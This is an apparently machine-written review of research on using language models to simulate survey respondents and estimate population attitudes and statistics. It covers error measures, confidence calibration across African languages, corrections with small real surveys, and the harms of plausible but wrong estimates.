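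The model also ranked countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. The worst case was whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, with a correlation of −0.82. On ten of the 11 questions, a low number means strong support. The prompts gave only the range of numbers, and the model apparently treated high numbers as support. Describing the two ends of the scale in words removed the difference between these questions and the others, and the same change worked with Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's estimates seem to have captured roughly which countries were more tolerant, but with the scale reversed.

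It is harder to establish what information the model draws on when given a country's name. Correlations were highest, at about 0.8, for trust in the police, parliament and the courts, and people write a great deal about how well these institutions work in different countries. Wang suggests that the model reproduces what people say about a country more than what its residents report about themselves. People similarly tend to agree about the character of other nations even when their views don't match the residents' measured personalities. The experiments can't separate knowledge of surveys from stereotypes, because both would produce the same correlation.

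The errors followed only a weak regional pattern. Across the 42 questions, the correlation between a country's real and simulated averages ranged from 0.69 in Bulgaria to 0.91 in Finland. Average error ranged from 0.16 to 0.22, and by that measure several Western European countries moved into the worse group. A model can therefore rely on one assumption per country without producing a large regional gap. But every country in the study takes part in a high-quality European survey, so the results don't show how good the assumption would be for a country outside it, such as Chad.

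### When the country's name matters

Wang gave the simulated respondents a false country name to test whether the model was using the name itself. On questions with ordinary scales, the typical correlation with the respondents' real country was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a false one. The false name lowered the correlation somewhat, but the other facts in the profile still gave some information about the real country.

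Powdthavee and Geiger also swapped names in their study of beliefs about climate action, and the swap changed each model's average error by less than one percentage point. They conclude that the models reasoned from the facts in the prompt rather than recalling memorised information about the country.

The two results are compatible because the prompts contained different information. The climate prompts described whole countries and already included the real share of people willing to contribute. The European prompts described individuals, so the name was the main source of information about the country.

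For a country that has no survey on the subject, a prompt can include income and average age but not people's attitudes. The model then has to infer those attitudes from whatever it associates with the country's name or with similar countries. If swapping country names has little effect in a prompt full of local data, that doesn't show the effect would also be small when the survey data is missing.

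### Useful averages from poor individual predictions

A defender of silicon sampling can reply that most users want an average, and an average can be right even when the individual predictions are poor. Insurers can predict the number of crashes next year quite well without knowing who will crash. If a model's errors for individuals are typically 2 points and unrelated to one another, the average for 685 people is off by about 2/√685, or 0.08 points.

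Simulating more people reduces errors that cancel out, but not errors shared across the whole sample. If the model places everyone in a country one point too high, the average is one point too high whether the sample contains 685 people or a million. The European averages had a shared error of this kind.

Poor individual predictions don't prove that the averages are bad. The best climate estimates had a correlation of 0.77 with the survey results for each country. In the European study, the countries with the most accurate averages were not the ones with the most accurate individual predictions. Switzerland's averages matched well and Israel's less well, but individual predictions were slightly better in Israel. Averages and individual predictions need separate tests, because a good result on one is only weak evidence of a good result on the other.

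Wang accepts using the model for exploratory rankings of countries, but only on topics where it has already done well against a survey and where no comparable country has survey data. If neighbouring countries have data, their average is a better estimate than the model's. Without such data, nobody can easily check whether the model's ranking holds in that region.

### Right totals from unreal people

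Simulated respondents can reproduce the share of people who give each answer to every question while matching no real person. Suppose two of four real people trust both the police and the courts, and the other two trust neither. A model simulates two people who trust only the police and two who trust only the courts. In both groups, half the people trust the police and half trust the courts, so a question-by-question comparison shows no error. But each simulated person holds a combination of views that nobody in the real group holds.

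Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measure this problem with the respondent coverage gap. They treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and define the distance between two people as the average difference between their answers. They then find the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one, and take the 95th percentile of these distances, which only 5% of people exceed. The gap is

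95th percentile of distances from real people to the nearest simulated person / 95th percentile of distances from real people to the nearest other real person

A gap of 1 means the simulated people cover the population as well as another sample of real people would. A gap of 1.3 means the people hardest to match are 30% further from their nearest simulated counterpart than they should be.

The researchers tested six models on the American part of the World Values Survey and on the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES). The models ranged from the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B to Llama 3.3 70B and included small commercial models from OpenAI and Google. The table compares the models with two statistical methods. One draws each answer independently from the real totals. The other, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces the correlations between pairs of answers.

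| Source of the simulated people | Gap, World Values Survey | Gap, ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Answers drawn separately | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Six language models, with totals corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six models did worse than drawing each answer separately, a method that isn't designed to create realistic people. The last row shows the results after Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match the real totals on every question. This reduced the gap but left it well above the copula's, although the adjusted answers would have looked excellent if only the totals had been compared.

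The statistical methods had an advantage because the researchers fitted and tested them on the same people. They show what is possible with real data, and a user without a survey couldn't build them. Every model also fell short of another sample of real people, a comparison that doesn't have this problem.

The researchers also measured the distance from each simulated person to the nearest real one, which showed that the models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B's simulated population had people unusually close to some real respondents but had no close match for others, so it was crowded around typical views. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano's simulated people were further from any real respondent than real people are from one another.

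Simulating more people narrowed the gap only slowly. Three of the models still had a gap above 1 with 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on the election survey than drawing answers separately, but no model in any setting did as well as the copula.

Odd combinations of views among the simulated people don't matter to a researcher who wants only the share of Americans who trust the police. They are a serious problem for someone who wants to know which people distrust both the police and the courts, or how a particular kind of voter would react to a policy. Both surveys cover only the United States, so they can't show whether the gap is larger elsewhere. But because the measure focuses on the people who are hardest to match, it can show that unusual respondents are missing even in a country with plentiful data.

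### Believable individuals in an impossible population

Simulated people can also look realistic individually but form a population that could not exist. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, found this when four inexpensive models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7) filled in mental-health questionnaires. Each model answered 60 times for each of 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status, giving 28,800 responses. Keough prompted the models to answer according to how likely the symptoms were for people with that combination of traits.

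The main questionnaire, the PHQ-8, asks about eight symptoms of depression and gives a total score from 0 to 24. A score of 10 or more usually indicates at least moderate depression. Keough checked individual cases against a rule from the standard diagnostic manual, which says that a person who scores that high should report low mood or loss of interest on at least half of days. Among the simulated people who scored 10 or more, 97.3% met this rule.

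The rule is lenient. When Keough kept each person's total but redrew the individual answers at random from those the same model had given for similar people, 89.6% still passed. Overall, the models did better than these random redraws, so they had learned something about how symptoms go together, but GLM-4.7 did no better than chance.

The averages were much less realistic. For every group that could be checked, the models' scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points higher than those in a large American health survey. The real group averages were only about 2 to 4. The table gives further comparisons for simulated people who were not transgender.

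| Measure | Real population | Simulated population |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 10 or more | 7.5% | 18.2% |
| Score of 5 to 9 | 15.4% | 55.3% |
| Score of 20 or more | 0.6% | 0% |
| Black average minus White average | +0.33 | −0.13 |
| Hispanic average minus White average | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| Asian average minus White average | −0.76 | −1.07 |

A clinician reading these cases one by one would probably find little to suspect, though no clinicians took part in the study. A researcher using them to study inequality would conclude that Black and White Americans have about the same level of symptoms, but the survey shows a small difference. Comparing the models would not have revealed the errors, because all four scored every group too high.

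Several features of the study make the gap look larger than it may be. The highest figure, 5.5 points, is for low-income people, but their profiles also mentioned Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes. Real low-income adults on Medicaid have higher scores, and comparing the profiles with that group reduces the error to 4.2 points. Symptoms have also become more common since most of the survey data were collected. Using the 2021–2023 survey reduces every error by about one point but eliminates none. The prompt also resembled a medical screening, where people tend to score higher than the general public, and using primary care patients as the comparison group cuts the overall error by about half.

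The missing severe cases are weaker evidence than the averages, because each model answered repeatedly for the same short profile. A model that had learned the full range of scores might still have given a typical one every time. Even so, anyone who builds a simulated population this way will get one with almost no severely ill people. Individual answers were also unstable, with two answers to the same prompt falling into different severity categories about a third of the time.

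Nobody can check the estimates for transgender people, one of the groups with the most distinctive results. A national survey asked about both depression and gender identity in 2022, but no released file contains both sets of answers. The simulated transgender women scored 2.7 points higher than other women, and the transgender men 3.4 points higher than other men. These estimates agree with the common belief that transgender people have higher rates of depression, but that agreement can't show whether the size of the difference is right. The difference ranged from 0.8 points in GPT-4o mini to 6.2 in Gemini 3 Flash.

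### Scoring differences between groups

A better test has to examine the differences between groups as well as the averages. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) give each set of estimates three scores between 0 and 1:

- Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between a group's real answers and its simulated answers.
- Adaptability compares how far apart the groups typically are in the simulation and in the survey. It is 1 if the distances are equal, and 0.5 if the simulated distances are half or double the real ones.
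- Structure is the rank correlation between the simulated and real distances for every pair of groups, with negative values counted as 0. It is high if the groups that resemble each other in the survey also do so in the simulation.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

The table applies this to an invented yes-or-no question. All the simulations get the average across the groups exactly right, at 40%.

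| Source | Group A | Group B | Group C | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 20% | 30% | 70% | | | | |
| Same answer for everyone | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.80 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Right answers, wrong groups | 30% | 70% | 20% | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Differences halved | 30% | 35% | 55% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.77 |

The researchers applied the scores to four questions from the World Values Survey, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. They divided respondents in five countries into as many as 687 narrow groups. They tested six open models, both as released and after further training, along with GPT-5.6 Terra and an older model for comparison. Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median accuracy score was 0.83, but the median structure score was 0.06.

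High accuracy required no knowledge of the groups. Giving every group the survey's overall distribution of answers was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of the 164 combinations. Some of the low structure may come from the survey itself, because groups this narrow tend to contain few people, so their measured differences are partly chance. But that can't explain why a method that ignores the groups was usually more accurate than the models.

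Larger differences between groups didn't solve the problem. Among the models as released, nine combinations exaggerated the differences between groups, but only one had a structure score above 0.1. Training models on Mexican survey answers moved their average for Mexico closer to the real one but slightly lowered the overall score within the country, so a developer who checked only the national average would have missed the decline.

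The overall score can be high even when a model ranks the groups backwards, because structure depends on the distances between groups and not on which group is higher. In the invented example, a model that answered 60%, 50% and 10% would reverse the order of the groups but get every distance right. Its adaptability and structure would both be 1 and its accuracy 0.6, giving an overall score of 0.84, higher than that of the model that only halved the differences. Wang found that models can rank countries backwards when the ends of a scale have no labels, so evaluators who use this score should also report whether the estimates put the groups in the right order.

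## Confidence scores and local data as checks on an estimate

When there is no survey to check a model's estimates against, its confidence scores may not reveal the worst ones. Tests with exam questions in African languages suggest that models often fail to assign low confidence to poor answers in the areas where they are least accurate. A small survey of the population is a more dependable check, and it can also be used to correct the estimate.

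### Calibration and ranking

Confidence is calibrated if answers given at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. It ranks answers well if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers measure ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

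*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 30% of questions correctly and reports 30% confidence every time. Its calibration is nearly perfect, but its ranking score is 0.5. The user learns that most of the answers are wrong, but not which ones. A model that gave 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would be badly calibrated, but a user who knew this pattern could remove all the wrong answers by discarding everything below 99%.

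An aid agency that has estimates for 50 countries but can check only ten needs confidence scores that rank the estimates well, so that it checks the ones most likely to be wrong. Calibration matters more when a model gives each person a probability, such as a 40% chance of having a job, and a researcher averages the probabilities to estimate the share of people in work. If the probabilities are calibrated for that population, their average equals the true share. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, point out that giving everyone the population average is calibrated by definition. Doing so requires already knowing the share that the researcher is trying to estimate.

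Good overall calibration, like high overall accuracy, can hide poor results for some populations. If nine in ten answers given at 80% confidence concern well-covered countries, those answers could be right 85% of the time and the rest only 35% of the time, yet 80% would be right overall.

### Confidence in 16 African languages

Grimbly tested confidence in English and 16 African languages, mainly on AfriMMLU, a set of 500 multiple-choice exam questions professionally translated into each language. The main results come from seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters: Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 in two sizes each, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Aya Expanse 8B. Grimbly measured a model's confidence as the probability the model assigned to the letter of its answer, and separately asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage.

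| Measure | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score, probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Ranking score, stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Share of questions answerable at the English error rate | 100% | 7.6% |
| The same share if ranking were perfect | 100% | 50.8% |

The third row gives the largest share of African-language questions that a model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, without exceeding its error rate on the full set of English questions. On average, the models had to leave more than nine questions in ten to a person or another system. Grimbly chose the confidence cut-off knowing which answers were right, so a real user would have to set it using other questions and might exceed the error rate.

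Low accuracy accounts for about half of the shortfall. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right in English and 35% in an African language, and the permitted error rate is set at the English rate of 30%. If its confidence scores ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the model could answer 50 of every 100 questions in the African language, with 35 right and 15 wrong. Poor ranking accounts for the rest of the shortfall, because confident wrong answers use up the permitted errors early.

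### Why recalibration does not raise the share

Developers can often repair a model's calibration by comparing its confidence with its results on test questions, then adjusting each confidence level to be more realistic. Grimbly did this separately for each model and language. In the African languages, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share of questions the models could answer at the same error rate as in English stayed at 7.5%.

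Recalibration changes the confidence scores but not their order. If three answers have confidence levels of 95%, 90% and 85%, recalibration might turn these into 50%, 40% and 30%. The first answer would still rank highest, even if it is wrong. Recalibration therefore helps users judge how seldom to trust the model, but not which answers to trust. It also requires questions with known answers in the language concerned.

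Other ways of measuring confidence did no better. In the African languages, the confidence percentages that models stated were further from their real accuracy than answer probabilities were, with average gaps of 0.56 and 0.43. In English, the two measures were about equally well calibrated. Grimbly also had models answer each question ten times and treated agreement among the answers as confidence. None of the three models tested at the English error rate could answer any African-language questions this way, even with 40 answers per question.

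### Harder questions or weaker confidence

The gap between the ranking scores of 0.82 and 0.60 may exist because the models' confidence is less informative in African languages, or because the questions are harder for the models in those languages. Confidence also ranks answers poorly on hard questions in English, with a ranking score of only 0.54 on the hardest tenth.

Grimbly therefore adjusted for difficulty, using the error rates of 5,226 other models on the English questions. The gap almost disappeared when Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, enough to bring English accuracy down to the African level. Comparing the languages on questions of equal English difficulty instead left between 54% and 91% of the gap, depending on the measure of difficulty and the weighting.

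Neither adjustment establishes the cause. The first compares African-language questions of all kinds with English questions chosen because models fail them. The second treats a question as equally hard in both languages, although the models answered the African version less accurately at almost every level of difficulty. The 7.6% is the same for users whatever the cause, but developers would like to know whether teaching a model more would also improve its confidence scores. It may, because ranking improved as accuracy rose across models and languages.

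Increasing Qwen2.5's size from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters raised accuracy from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. The ranking gap was also wider at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. Machine-translating the questions into English closed about a quarter of the gap at equal difficulty.

Grimbly tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters on exam questions, not population estimates. It varied the language of the question, which is a different problem from asking in English about Chad. Still, the study shows that confidence can stop being informative where accuracy drops, so a developer who wants users to rely on confidence scores should test them against official statistics for each country.

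### Predicting Americans' incomes

An older study by Cruz and colleagues tested a task closer to population estimation. They gave descriptions of people in the US Census Bureau's yearly survey to 17 language models from 2024 or earlier, and asked for the probability that each person met some condition. In the main test, the models used ten characteristics, such as age, schooling and occupation, to estimate the probability that a person earned more than $50,000. People with the same characteristics earn different amounts, so even a perfect model would often have to give an intermediate probability, such as 40%.

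Most of the models ranked people well. GPT-4o mini scored 0.85, better than a logistic regression trained on data from 1.5 million people (0.79) but worse than boosted decision trees (0.90). The models were poorly calibrated when they chose between two lettered answers. Models trained to follow instructions were overconfident, with many scores near 0 or 1.

Asking for the probability as a number improved calibration in most of these models. GPT-4o mini's average gap between predicted and real frequencies fell from 0.24 to 0.05, but its ranking score also fell, to 0.83. Grimbly found the opposite in African languages, where confidence stated as a number was the worse calibrated kind. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but a prompt that produces well-calibrated probabilities for Americans may not do so elsewhere.

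Calibration also differed between groups. Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores that were on average 0.17 lower than those it gave Asian people who were equally likely to have a high income. For Yi 34B, the difference was 0.13. These were the two worst cases, and some models erred in the other direction. A single recalibration for the whole country would not remove these differences. Cruz and colleagues conclude that researchers will probably always need at least a little real data to judge how well a model describes a population.

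### Correcting an average with a small survey

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use a small amount of real data to correct a model's estimate as well as judge it. Their method generalises an older technique from survey statistics. To estimate average life satisfaction in a country, a statistics office would do the following:

1. Have the model predict the answer of every adult in a large file, such as a census, and average the predictions.
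2. Interview a small random sample of adults, and subtract the model's prediction for each of them from their real answer.
3. Add the average of these differences to the model's average.

As a formula,

corrected average = model's average for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) among the people interviewed

Suppose the model's average is 5.8 for everyone and 5.6 for the 200 people interviewed, whose real average is 4.5. The model is 1.1 points too high for the people interviewed, so the corrected average is 5.8 − 1.1 = 4.7.

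The survey alone would have given 4.5. The extra 0.2 is the difference between the model's two averages, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many people with characteristics that go with low satisfaction. If the model's predictions were two points higher for everyone, both averages would rise by two and the corrected average would still be 4.7. The model's overall bias cancels out, so the office doesn't have to know its size or source.

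The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid however bad the model is, given a reasonably large random sample. But bad predictions can make this interval wider than the one from the survey alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by adjusting how much the model counts:

corrected average = survey average + λ × (model's average for everyone − model's average for the people interviewed)

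Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses the survey alone. In the example, λ = 0.5 would give 4.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 4.6. The office calculates the best λ from the data. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes the best λ as closely related to the correlation between real and predicted answers, so predictions with little correlation to the real answers get a weight near zero.

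### Where the correction saves interviews

With many predictions and the best λ, a survey of n people is as precise as an ordinary survey of

n / (1 − r²)

people, where r is the correlation between real and predicted answers. If r is 0.7, then 200 interviews are worth 200 / (1 − 0.49), or about 392. On a yes-or-no question that divides the population evenly, this narrows the margin of error from about 7 percentage points to 5.

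The table compares this with correlations from real tests. The last column gives the number of interviews needed to match an ordinary survey of 400 people.

| Source of the predictions | r | Value of 200 interviews | Interviews needed to match 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language models, attitudes within European countries | 0.03 | 200 | 400 |
| Regression on demographics and politics, the same attitudes | 0.21 | 209 | 382 |
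| GPT-5-mini, Americans' rating of their own health | 0.44 | 248 | 323 |
| Invented example | 0.70 | 392 | 204 |

At a correlation of 0.03, about the highest typical value Wang found within European countries, the model does not reduce the number of interviews needed. The original method, which lacks the adjustment, would make the estimate less precise. If the predictions varied as much as the real answers, 200 interviews combined with the model would give only as much precision as about 103 interviews alone.

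The GPT-5-mini figure comes from *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026), which applied the method to 83 questions from two American surveys on opinions and health, with more than three million census bureau records as the large file. For estimating averages, the best language-model predictions were equivalent to slightly under 3% more interviews. Statistical models trained on real survey answers were equivalent to about 7% to 12% more interviews, and as much as 36% more for questions such as people's health.

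Language models have an advantage on questions that no survey has asked before, because they don't need past answers. A statistical model needed about 1,000 real answers to predict Americans' ratings of their own health as well as GPT-5-mini did with none. Poor countries with few past surveys could benefit most from this advantage, if the models predicted their residents' answers as well as they predicted Americans'.

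The correction therefore protects every population from the model's bias, but it saves the most money where the model already predicts differences between individuals well. Powdthavee and Geiger found larger errors in national averages for poorer and less connected countries. The savings may not be smaller there, because a model can overestimate a country's average satisfaction and still predict which residents are more satisfied than others. But if scarce data also makes predictions for individuals less accurate, the countries that struggle most to pay for surveys will save the least.

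### What the correction can't repair

The people interviewed and the people in the large file have to represent the same population. An office can't interview Kenyans and use the result to correct an estimate for Chad unless it has reason to think the model makes the same errors in both countries. The method also doesn't fix faults in the survey. If interviewers never visit refugee camps, the corrected average leaves out refugees just as the ordinary one does.

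The large file has to contain the characteristics the model uses, recorded in the same way as in the survey. A country whose last census is 20 years old may not have such a file. Very small samples also make the correction unstable, so an estimate for rural women needs a reasonable number of interviews with rural women, even if the national sample is large.

Some questions in a survey need fewer interviews than others. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed budget among questions before collecting any new answers, using past questions that have both human and model responses. Countries with few past surveys have less of this paired data for planning.

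### Looking up official figures

Looking up a published statistic is better than estimating it. Retrieval software searches a set of documents or tables and places what it finds in the prompt. Afolabi and colleagues recommend retrieving African statistics from official tables, but they didn't test this.

*AfriEconQA* (2026) tests language models on 4,138 questions based on World Bank economic reports. A Qwen model's answers exactly matched the reference answers 16.2% of the time without documents and 42.6% of the time with retrieval. A more lenient score, assigned by another language model, also rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Many answers were still wrong with retrieval, and the errors included confusion between similar indicators and between years.

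Such mistakes are easy to make with official statistics. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) tested models on writing database queries to answer questions. Statistical offices often publish nearly identical tables for different years, partly because municipal boundaries change, and simple search methods often fail to tell them apart. Even when the models were given the right tables, their queries returned the correct result only 3% to 12% of the time. Under more lenient scoring, the range was 6% to 16%, and some of the remaining failures were correct answers in the wrong format.

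General web search gave mixed results for American counties, so retrieving figures from a curated set of official tables is probably safer than searching the open web. Retrieval also gives the user a source and date to check, which a figure recalled from training lacks. But retrieval, like the DHS Program's AI assistant, can't supply a figure that nobody has measured.

### Training models on survey answers

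Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower set of examples, such as real survey results. It can produce estimates for countries that weren't among the examples, so it is the only one of these remedies that is meant to help where no local figure exists.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, tested this with the World Values Survey. They trained seven open models on results from 46 countries to match the probability of each answer to the share of people who chose it. They then tested the models on other countries, including eight in Africa. The table shows how closely Llama 3 8B Instruct's estimates for the African countries resembled the real answer distributions, where 1 means identical. For the last column, the researchers replaced the country's name in the prompt with a randomly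 chosen one.

| Questions | Before training | After training | After training, random country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also used in training | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| New | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |

Training helped considerably, but about three-quarters of the improvement on familiar questions, and more than four-fifths on new ones, remained when the prompt named a random country. The model had mostly learned how people around the world tend to answer such questions, which is useful but will help least in countries with unusual views. Cao and colleagues found that simpler methods, such as copying the most similar examples, generally did worse than training. The trained models' estimates also varied less between countries than the real answers did.

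Training can also make a model more accurate while erasing much of the disagreement within a country. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained Tulu 3 70B, an open model, on individual answers to 15 World Values Survey questions and tested it on six others. The share of answers it predicted exactly rose from 49.7% to 57.9%. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6%. The predictions kept only half the real spread of answers, and the loss was very uneven.

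| Country | Answers predicted exactly | Share of the real spread kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 11% |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 16% |
| United States | 53.1% | 73% |
| United Kingdom | 53.5% | 87% |

The model's predictions were more accurate for Nigeria than for the United States, but they missed differences among Nigerian respondents that the profiles could have explained. Even good predictions vary less than real answers, and Ziaei estimates that the best possible guesses from these profiles would keep about 31% of the spread on average. The predictions for Nigeria kept less than that, as did those for Ethiopia and Kenya.

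The survey training deepened this inequality, which began when developers trained the model to follow instructions. Llama 3.1 70B, the model Tulu 3 was built from, showed no gap in spread between the study's five Western countries and the other seven. Instruction training left 81% of the spread for the Western countries and 43% for the others. After the survey training, the figures were 76% and 33%.

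One test question asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The trained model and GPT-4o both predicted 1 for all 1,544 people in 11 countries. The real average in Kenya was 3.44. Identical predictions also can't make a corrected survey more precise, because they contain no information about who answers differently.

All 12 countries in Ziaei's test were in the training data, so the results don't show how the model would do in a new country. Cao and colleagues tested new countries, but only with models of at most 32 billion parameters. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) reports that training four open models on American surveys reduced their errors on new topics by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternatives, but only for American groups.

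### What has to exist first

Each remedy depends on data that someone has to collect or publish beforehand.

| Remedy | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Using confidence to choose between estimates | Known answers for similar populations, to test the ranking |
| Recalibration | Known answers for the same population or language |
| Correction with a survey | A random sample of the population and a large file describing it |
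| Retrieval | A published figure that software can find |
| Fine-tuning | Survey results on similar questions, usually from other countries, and a model that the user can retrain |

Fine-tuning and correction can be combined. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and correction when few human answers are available. According to Ziaei, it found biases of 24% to 86% in uncorrected simulations. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) summarises the 2025 paper's results as showing that the methods complement one another, and also describes a training method that reduced the real data required by 53% to 69%.

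But a researcher can't simply use the same interviews to train a model and to correct its estimates, because the model would look too accurate for the people it had learned from. For statistical models, Wei and Zhu divide the sample into parts and predict the answers in each part with a model trained on the others. With only 200 interviews, each model would have little to learn from. Training on other countries' surveys and keeping all the local interviews for the correction would usually make more sense.

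Even a small local survey can be expensive, because the office running it has to draw a random sample, train interviewers and send them to remote places. These costs don't halve when the number of interviews does, so a model that halves the interviews needed may save much less than half the money. The cheapest option is often to add a few questions to a survey that is already going ahead. The answers also show how far the model's estimates for that country can be trusted.

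## The harms of plausible but wrong estimates

A wrong estimate harms people when someone relies on it to decide what to do for them or what to believe about them. The best-documented problem so far is that journalists and pollsters have presented simulated answers as the views of real people. Experiments show that models misdescribe some groups. The more serious claims, that wrong estimates deprive people of aid or lead governments to drop surveys, are still supported only by argument.

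### Simulated answers in the news

In March 2026 the American news site Axios reported, in a story about maternal health, that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. *AI polls are fake polls* points out that the figure came from a simulation by Aaru, in which the "people" were language models. Weatherby and Recht write in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good* that Axios later added an editor's note and a clarification.

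The case shows that a simulated figure can reach readers without being labeled as simulated. It doesn't show that the figure was wrong or that anyone made a decision because of it. But even if a figure is right about the majority, it can hide a group of women who have good reason to distrust their doctors, and people making maternal health policy would need to identify that group.

Around the same time, a pollster called the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to an online sample of 373 people. The agents made up 23% of the combined sample, so if their support for a policy was 20 points higher than the people's, they would have raised the result by almost 5 points. Counting all 487 as people would also reduce the calculated margin of error from 5.1 points to about 4.4, even though the pollster had not surveyed any more people.

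### Aid sent to the wrong region

Two regions of an imaginary country have a million people each. In the north 40% of people need food aid, and in the south 10% do. The government has $50 million, enough to buy a $100 package for each of the 500,000 people in need. It divides the money in proportion to need, so the north should get 80% of it.

Officials have no recent survey, so they ask a model, which estimates that 29.5% of people in the north and 20.5% in the south need aid. Both estimates look plausible, they rank the regions correctly, and their average is right. But the north gets only 59% of the money, enough for 295,000 packages. This leaves 105,000 people in need there without one, and the south gets 105,000 more packages than it needs.

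The estimates in this example keep only 30% of the real difference between the regions. The table shows what happens at other levels of compression.

| Share of the real difference kept | North's share of the money | People in need who get nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0 |
| 70% | 71% | 45,000 |
| 30% | 59% | 105,000 |
| 0% | 50% | 150,000 |

The models in the 64-country study underestimated differences in life satisfaction by roughly as much as in the third row, but that study did not cover the need for aid.

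The harm an error does depends on the rule for dividing the money. If the government could help only one region and chose the needier one, the compressed estimates would do no harm. If it funded every region where at least 30% of people were in need, the north would get nothing, because its estimate is half a point too low. The harm also depends on the kind of error. Doubling both true figures would leave the north's share at 80%, while adding ten points to both would cut it to 71%.

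Research on disaster response comes closest to testing this harm in practice. *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models* (Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could name the country of a given city. Llama 2 was right for 94% of European capitals and 83% of African ones. BERT, a much smaller and older model, was right for 74% and 56%. The researchers conclude that regions prone to natural disasters are often the ones that models have the least knowledge of. However, GPT-3.5 did better on African capitals (91%) than on European ones (82%), so the pattern may not hold for current models.

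Decoupes and colleagues also describe how geographical errors in language models could affect relief work. During a flood, responders receive many reports of the same event and have to merge the duplicates. The models' internal representations place African cities too far from their neighbours, so software built on them might record one flood as two when the reports come from neighbouring towns.

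However, the researchers' own check did not find the expected disadvantage. They examined published scores for four small language models that sorted more than 77,000 tweets about 19 disasters into categories such as rescue work and infrastructure damage. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.87 for an earthquake in Ecuador and 0.85 for one in Mexico, but only 0.69 for Hurricane Dorian. The type of disaster seemed to matter more than the country.

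The tweets from Ecuador and Mexico may have been easier to sort. All the tweets were in English. Among those that mentioned a place, about 85% of the tweets on the Ecuador earthquake named only the country, compared with about 15% for hurricanes in the United States. The test therefore can't show how well a model would handle a message in a local language about a particular village. It also gives no evidence that poor coverage has sent relief to the wrong place.

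### Estimates instead of surveys

A convincing estimate can make a survey look unnecessary. A ministry might be able to afford a survey with a typical error of 2 points, but already have a free estimate from a model. The ministry assumes the estimate is off by about 3 points, because that was the model's average error in countries with good surveys. The survey then seems to reduce the error by only one point, which may not justify the cost.

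If the model's real error for this country is 10 points, a survey would have reduced the error by eight points. The ministry decides based on the error it expects, and without a survey it can't easily learn that its expectation was wrong. News Arena India observes that a carmaker that trains a self-driving car on synthetic images still tests it extensively in the real world before selling it. A ministry that uses simulated opinion instead of a survey doesn't check its estimates against real people's answers.

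The mistake can also last, because the model has no new survey to learn from as the population changes, and later models may train on articles that repeat the earlier estimate. The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) warns of a related problem, that statistics can keep circulating after an office has discontinued or replaced them.

No government is known to have dropped an official survey because a language model could supply the figures, so this harm remains a prediction. The recent losses to the Demographic and Health Surveys followed a cut in American aid. Marlar and Ritter write in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that Gallup, a large polling company, will not use simulated answers for its published population estimates. Gallup is testing agents that Simile builds from interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's American panel,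 and it plans to measure how quickly the agents' predictions go out of date.

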